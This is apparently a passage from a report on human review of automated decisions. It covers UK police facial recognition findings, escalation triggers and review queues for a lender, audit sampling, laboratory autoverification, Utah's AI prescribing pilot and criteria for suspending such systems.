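The Home Office asked for an inspection when it published the test results, and His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage, quotes the report's central finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition,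 which works on existing images. Some investigators did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the match that they took inappropriate action.

These findings contradict the assurance that investigators always seek other evidence. We can't tell from them how often the safeguard failed, because they use words such as "some" and "a small number" instead of rates. The inspectors also found that operators submitted blurred images and images with several faces, which make the results less reliable. The laboratory's error rates were measured on good photographs, so they don't apply to those searches.

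According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Operators therefore had to examine the results of about 215,000 searches. The 74% is even higher than the 56% from before the threshold was raised in 2024, though the two figures may count different things. It does not suggest that the stricter setting has returned.

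Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objected that police were also failing to log their use of the technology. Without a log, nobody can later tell whether a suspect was first identified by a witness or by a similarity score, which makes it harder to find the cause of wrongful arrests like Choudhury's.

A better algorithm may reduce the problem. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant differences between groups at some settings in independent tests. Operational testing was due in early 2026. When Wilding and Booth reported on Choudhury's arrest in 2026, the new system was still under development. The inspectors' report in November described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the replacement was not yet in use during the inspection. Any improvement may also depend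 on which setting police use. The old algorithm also had settings without significant bias in false positives, and police gave one up after a month.

In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings, the government announced plans for new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

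### Who set the threshold and what reviewers could check

In all three settings, a person must act before anything happens to the candidate, patient or suspect, so every reviewer is a gate by Baum and Laux's test. The arrangements around the reviewers differ a good deal.

| | Jobindex | Swedish screening | Police database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the cut-off | The company fixed the list at 100 names; each recruiter decided whether to use it | Researchers, before the trial began | National police chiefs, who raised it and then reversed the change |
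| What the reviewer saw | The AI's list and CVs, without names, photographs or gender | The scan, the AI's score and, at higher risk, its marks | The suspect's image and the faces the algorithm had picked |
| Further evidence | The recruiter's own search of the database | A second reader for high-risk scans; further tests for women called back | Alibis, witnesses and other enquiries, which investigators did not always pursue |

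The Swedish researchers fixed their threshold in advance and counted cancers among all the women, including those whose scans only one person had read, so they could find out what the rule missed. The police chiefs changed their threshold in response to complaints about lost leads, which police forces notice at once. A false match mainly harms people outside the police, and usually nobody counts that harm. In terms of the earlier formula, the forces had included the harm from a lost lead but left out most of the harm from an error.

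What a reviewer should see depends on the error they are meant to catch. Hiding names and photographs suits recruiting, because a candidate's gender should not count and the recruiter can judge the CV without it. Police can't hide the face in a face search, but they could have a second officer compare the photographs without knowing which face the algorithm ranked first or what the first officer decided. That would remove the pressure to agree, but the resemblance that misled the first officer could still mislead the second.

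Radiologists also look at the same image as the AI, so human review can be useful even when both rely on the same evidence. But a woman called back after screening has further imaging and often a biopsy before anyone treats her for cancer, and those tests can show that both the AI and the radiologist were wrong. Choudhury's alibi could likewise have shown that the face match was wrong if anyone had checked it before he was arrested.

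Police could test their operators' visual checks with 3,914 searches the laboratory already has, in which every match is known to be false. Operators could review the faces those searches returned, mixed with genuine matches and ordinary casework so that they don't know they are being tested. The share of false matches they accept in each ethnic group would show whether visual checks correct the algorithm's bias, leave it unchanged or add to it.

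## Building a complete escalation rule

A confidence threshold is only one part of an escalation rule. It can miss an application with a mistyped income, because the system may be very confident in a decision based on the wrong figure. It also works only if officers have time to read every case the system sends. A complete rule needs other triggers, a plan for when reviewers can't keep up, and checks on the cases that weren't escalated.

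### Six triggers

Suppose the lender has enough staff to escalate 800 of its 10,000 monthly applications, or 8%. Its costs would justify many more reviews, so it has to choose these 800 carefully. The table shows one way to divide them among triggers, using invented numbers. Each application counts only under the first trigger it sets off.

| Trigger | The lender's version | Failure it is meant to catch | Cases a month |
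|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or out-of-range input | No payslip, or an income outside the range in past records | A confident decision based on a gap or a typing error | 100 |
| High stakes | A loan above 40,000 dollars | An error that costs far more than usual | 50 |
| Low confidence | Confidence below 55% | A close call that could go either way | 400 |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | At least two of ten reruns reach the other decision | A decision that depends on chance | 100 |
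| Adverse decision | Refusal of someone who has repaid an earlier loan | A confident refusal that conflicts with other evidence | 100 |
| Request | The applicant asks for a person | A mistake that only the applicant can see | 50 |

This order saves money because it avoids paying for ten reruns of an application that has no payslip. The rule could instead account for high stakes through the cost of an error. If a mistake on a large loan costs 5,000 dollars, the formula gives a threshold of 99.6%, so in practice an officer reads nearly all large loan applications.

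Escalating only cases with low confidence or disagreement would miss the 300 parents whose leave the system confidently counts as unemployment. Sending every refusal to an officer would reach all of them. The lender refuses 3,600 people a month, 900 of them wrongly, so officers would find a mistake in one file out of four, but the reviews would take 900 hours. The version in the table takes less time but reaches only parents who have borrowed before.

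A request can bring in information that the lender doesn't have, such as why a parent's pay stopped. Requests work best if the refusal letter gives the reason. A parent can spot the mistake if the letter says "unemployed for nine months", but not if it says "insufficient score". Some people will never ask, so requests can't replace the other triggers.

### When reviewers can't keep up

At 15 minutes each, 800 reviews take 200 hours a month. The lender needs more staff time than that, because cases don't arrive evenly. *Certification under Cheap Generation*, a 2026 paper about journals overwhelmed by AI-written submissions, uses a standard queueing formula. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) treats the reviewers as a single server that can complete $\mu$ cases a day while $\lambda$ arrive, so that the average time from arrival to decision is

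$$T = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

With 250 staff hours a month, the lender's officers can review 50 cases per working day. If 40 cases arrive each day, the average time from arrival to the end of review is a tenth of a day. It rises to a whole day if 49 arrive, and at 50 the queue grows without limit.

Suppose a recession doubles the escalation rate to 16%. The officers need 400 hours a month and have 250, so the backlog grows by 600 cases a month. After three months, 1,800 people are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait 36 working days.

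The lender could handle the 600 extra cases each month in several ways. Assume that half of these applicants would repay, that the system decides 60% of the cases correctly, and that each error costs $500.

| What the lender does | Wrong decisions | Cost in dollars | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves them all | 300 | 150,000 | The lender, and borrowers who can't repay |
| Refuses them all | 300 | 150,000 | Applicants who would have repaid |
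| Lets the system decide | 240 | 120,000 | Both |
| Makes them wait | None at first | Depends on the wait | Applicants |
| Hires more officers, who are wrong in 20% of cases | 120 | 72,000, including 12,000 for reviews | Both |

Hiring is the cheapest option with a known cost, even if the officers make many mistakes. Until the new staff arrive, the best default depends on who would suffer from an error. An unreviewed face match should count as no match. A benefits agency might pay a claimant while the claim awaits review, because a delay could leave someone without food. Automatic refusal is tempting for a lender because wrongly refused applicants never appear in the repayment records.

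Officers may also hurry. If 250 hours must cover 1,600 cases, each gets about nine minutes, and a report on completed reviews would look excellent even though the reviews were rushed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on review hours, so that overload creates a visible backlog instead of lowering quality unnoticed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) goes further, treating a reviewer's accuracy as changing with the work they have already done and setting upper and lower limits on their load.

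A better rule would also take the queue into account before it escalates a case. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, proved that the best threshold depends on the number of cases already waiting, $b$:

$$\tau(b) = 1-\frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

Here $c_e$ is the cost of an error, and $M(b)$ is the cost of the review plus the extra cost of adding one more case to the queue. With no queue, $M$ might be the lender's 20 dollars, which gives the familiar threshold of 96%. If a long queue adds 80 dollars, the threshold falls to 80%. When the queue is full, the system can't escalate. The proof assumes the reviewers are always right.

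Saketos and colleagues also addressed a problem with learning from reviews. The system finds out how accurate it is at each confidence level only from cases that a person has finished reviewing. If it happens to get the first few right, it may stop escalating that level and never discover that it was wrong to. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. If all $N$ reviewed answers were right, and the system expects $T$ cases in total, that figure is

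$$(T\ln T)^{-1/N}$$

With 50,000 cases, ten correct answers out of ten give an assumed accuracy of only 27%, while 100 out of 100 give 88%. In a test on 50,000 medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it made a large difference when they were slower.

Earlier work dealt with parts of this problem. Saketos and colleagues cite Alves and colleagues, who assigned cases to several experts with individual workload limits, and Lykouris and Weng, who controlled which cases enter human review while the classifier was still learning. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method for learning what each reviewer is good at while keeping everyone within a long-run capacity limit.

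### Random checks and cases with known answers

Suppose 360 of the 800 escalated decisions are wrong and the officers correct most of them. The other 1,240 mistakes are among the 9,200 decisions that nobody reviewed. The officers' records would omit these mistakes, so the safeguard would appear to work well.

To find these, the lender can draw 300 of the 9,200 at random each month and have officers decide them without seeing the system's answer. This takes 75 hours. If the officers find no errors, the highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

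$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives $p$ = 0.99%, or about 1%. For any clean sample of $n$ cases, the limit is roughly $3/n$. A limit of 1% still allows 92 wrong decisions a month.

With 1,240 errors in 9,200 decisions, the lender's sample of 300 would contain about 40 errors, and about ten of those would involve parents returning from leave. An officer who reads ten such files in a month has a fair chance of noticing what they have in common. If the lender drew all 300 cases from refusals, nearly thirty would involve these parents, but the result would describe only refusals. The software has to pick the cases, because the calculation is invalid if officers choose files that look interesting.

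An officer's opinion can be wrong. Repayments will eventually show which approvals were mistakes. To learn about its refusals, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly refuse and accept some losses.

The officers need testing too. The lender can mix cases with known answers into their ordinary queue, including both right and wrong decisions by the system. Some can be past loans with a full repayment history, and others can be invented applications that the lender's written policy settles, such as one with an employer's letter confirming parental leave. An officer who corrects 24 of 40 planted errors has an estimated correction rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Forty planted errors are therefore enough to identify an officer who accepts everything, but not to rank two competent ones. Some of the planted errors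 should be shown with high confidence scores, since an officer who handles close calls well may still accept a wrong refusal when the system reports high confidence.

### How laboratories release blood test results

Hospital laboratories already use escalation rules with several triggers. In autoverification, software sends routine test results straight to the doctor and holds the rest for a laboratory specialist. The rules are usually simple enough to write down and involve no language model.

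*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large Beijing hospital. The system holds a result if quality control has failed, the analyser reports a fault such as a clotted sample, a value falls outside the middle 99% of past results, or the hormone levels form an implausible combination. A delta check also holds any result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one within 60 days.

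"Too much" has a precise definition here. Two measurements of an unchanged patient will differ a little because the analyser varies (by $CV_A$) and so does the body (by $CV_I$). The reference change value is the largest difference that these would normally produce:

$$RCV = \sqrt{2}\times 1.96\times\sqrt{CV_A^2+CV_I^2}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both measurements vary. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, with variations of 7.1% and 21.2%, the limit is 62%. For free T4, another thyroid measure, it is 29%. A delta check can catch a swapped sample even when the result would be normal for someone else.

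The lender could use the same idea for returning customers. If someone had a steady job on last year's application and now appears as unemployed, the application would go to an officer, who could ask whether they were on leave. The check can't help new customers or new patients.

The Beijing system released 75.2% of 57,488 samples without manual review. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports a similar rate of 78.9% for blood-clotting tests, and *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* reports about 80% for a diabetes test. In the diabetes laboratory, the delta check held only about 1% of results, those that had changed by more than 8.5%. In Beijing, it accounted for 26% of held results.

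Triggers that each fire rarely can together send many cases to people. Each of the four clotting tests passed more than 90% of the time, but all four passed together only 79% of the time. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports a larger drop in another laboratory, where 71% of individual tests passed but only 21% of tubes had every test pass. If the lender's six triggers each fired independently on 3% of applications, together they would escalate 17%, double what its officers can handle.

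The evidence on errors is thinner than the evidence on release rates. During a five-day trial in Beijing, senior technologists checked a random 151 of the 4,540 released results and found no errors. By the same calculation as before, the error rate could still have been as high as 2%, or about 90 results. The laboratory later sampled 381 held results and found 36 that the software had held only because its limits were too tight. Widening the limits raised the release rate to 77.8%, and the median time to a result fell from 122 minutes to 89. But the check of 151 results came before this change, so it doesn't measure the error rate under the wider limits.

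### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne creams and gels after a face scan and a questionnaire. The company's 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists several triggers that stop the software from prescribing, including severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and being under 18. A patient can also ask for a person at any point without giving a reason. The office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases.

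Physicians' involvement decreases in stages, as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports from the company's announcement:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
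3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

The state's page matches the company's account, although ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. Each move to a new stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

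The table shows what 100 and 500 reviewed patients can establish. The upper limits are at 95% confidence.

| | 100 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate compatible with no errors found | 3% | 0.6% |
| Highest disagreement rate compatible with 5% observed | 10% | 7% |
| Highest error rate in a group that makes up 15% of patients, if it had no errors | 18% | 4% |
| Chance of seeing no case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

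The first stage can therefore reveal a system that is often wrong, but it can't establish that the system meets the 95% target. If physicians would agree with 93% of its prescriptions overall, the system would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% in the first 100. That risk seems acceptable for mild acne treatments, where most mistakes do little lasting harm, but it would be reckless for insulin. The third row matters because the software works from photographs of faces and could be less accurate for some skin tones, which an overall target could hide.

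Physicians' agreement with the software also doesn't prove that it is accurate. In the first stage, they see the software's prescription before they approve it, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that some will accept advice they would not have thought of themselves. The state could test for this by mixing in a few prescriptions known to be wrong.

Utah partly addressed the sample-size problem by changing one of its gates. Another company, Doctronic, runs a pilot that renews existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, so a long record with one kind of drug no longer counts towards another. Pooled hiring audits would benefit from the same change.

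In November the state published a draft law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed the software's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. Only the first stage of the acne pilot would meet that definition. The later reviews can still find mistakes, but the patient may already be using the cream.

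### Turning mistakes into new tests

Suppose an officer working through the monthly sample finds a parent whom the system refused for being unemployed. Reversing the refusal helps that parent. To help the others, the lender has to do more:

1. The officer records the reason, "leave counted as unemployment", rather than just "overturned".
2. A second officer confirms the mistake, because an override can be wrong or biased too.
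3. An engineer adds parental leave to 500 past applications and compares the changes in the decisions with the changes after a harmless rewording.
4. Once the engineers have fixed the problem, they repeat the test before every update, since a new version can fail on cases that an old one handled well.
5. The lender looks for past applicants it refused for the same reason and reconsiders them.

The engineers should set aside some of the 500 applications and not use them when fixing the system. If they adjust the system until it passes all 500, those passes will be weak evidence of how it will handle the next parent's application.

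Overrides on escalated cases help find rules that are too strict, as the held results did in Beijing. The random sample is much better for finding confident errors because it includes decisions that set off no trigger. Outsiders can look for further failures, as in Utah, where independent auditors review the pilots' decision logs and stress-test the software's guardrails.

### When to suspend the system

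The lender should decide before launch what would make it stop using the system, because once many people depend on the system, they will resist switching it off. Utah's rule requires a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The software then loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

A lender makes mistakes every month, so it also needs a numerical limit. It expects about 40 errors in its sample of 300. If it suspends the system at 55 or more, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 1% of months. A rise in the true error rate from 13.5% to 18% would trigger one about half the time in any given month, and a doubling would almost certainly trigger one. If a pattern of discrimination is confirmed, the lender shouldn't wait for the count to reach 55.

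Suspending the system also requires staff. Having officers decide all 10,000 applications would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 15 full-time people, and a lender that has kept only two officers can't credibly threaten to switch the system off. It could more easily suspend part of the system, for example by sending officers every refusal that involves a gap in employment. If there were 400 of these a month, reviewing them would take 100 hours. But if the planted cases show that officers miss most errors, the lender has to retrain or replace them before it sends its reviewers more work.

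Even with clear limits, people can disagree about whether to stop. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill met the standard of care. The Office of AI Policy, which can end a pilot at any time, declined to suspend it. The office's objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, so it had reasons to continue that the board didn't share. A lender would create a similar conflict if it let the manager responsible for review costs decide when to suspend the system.
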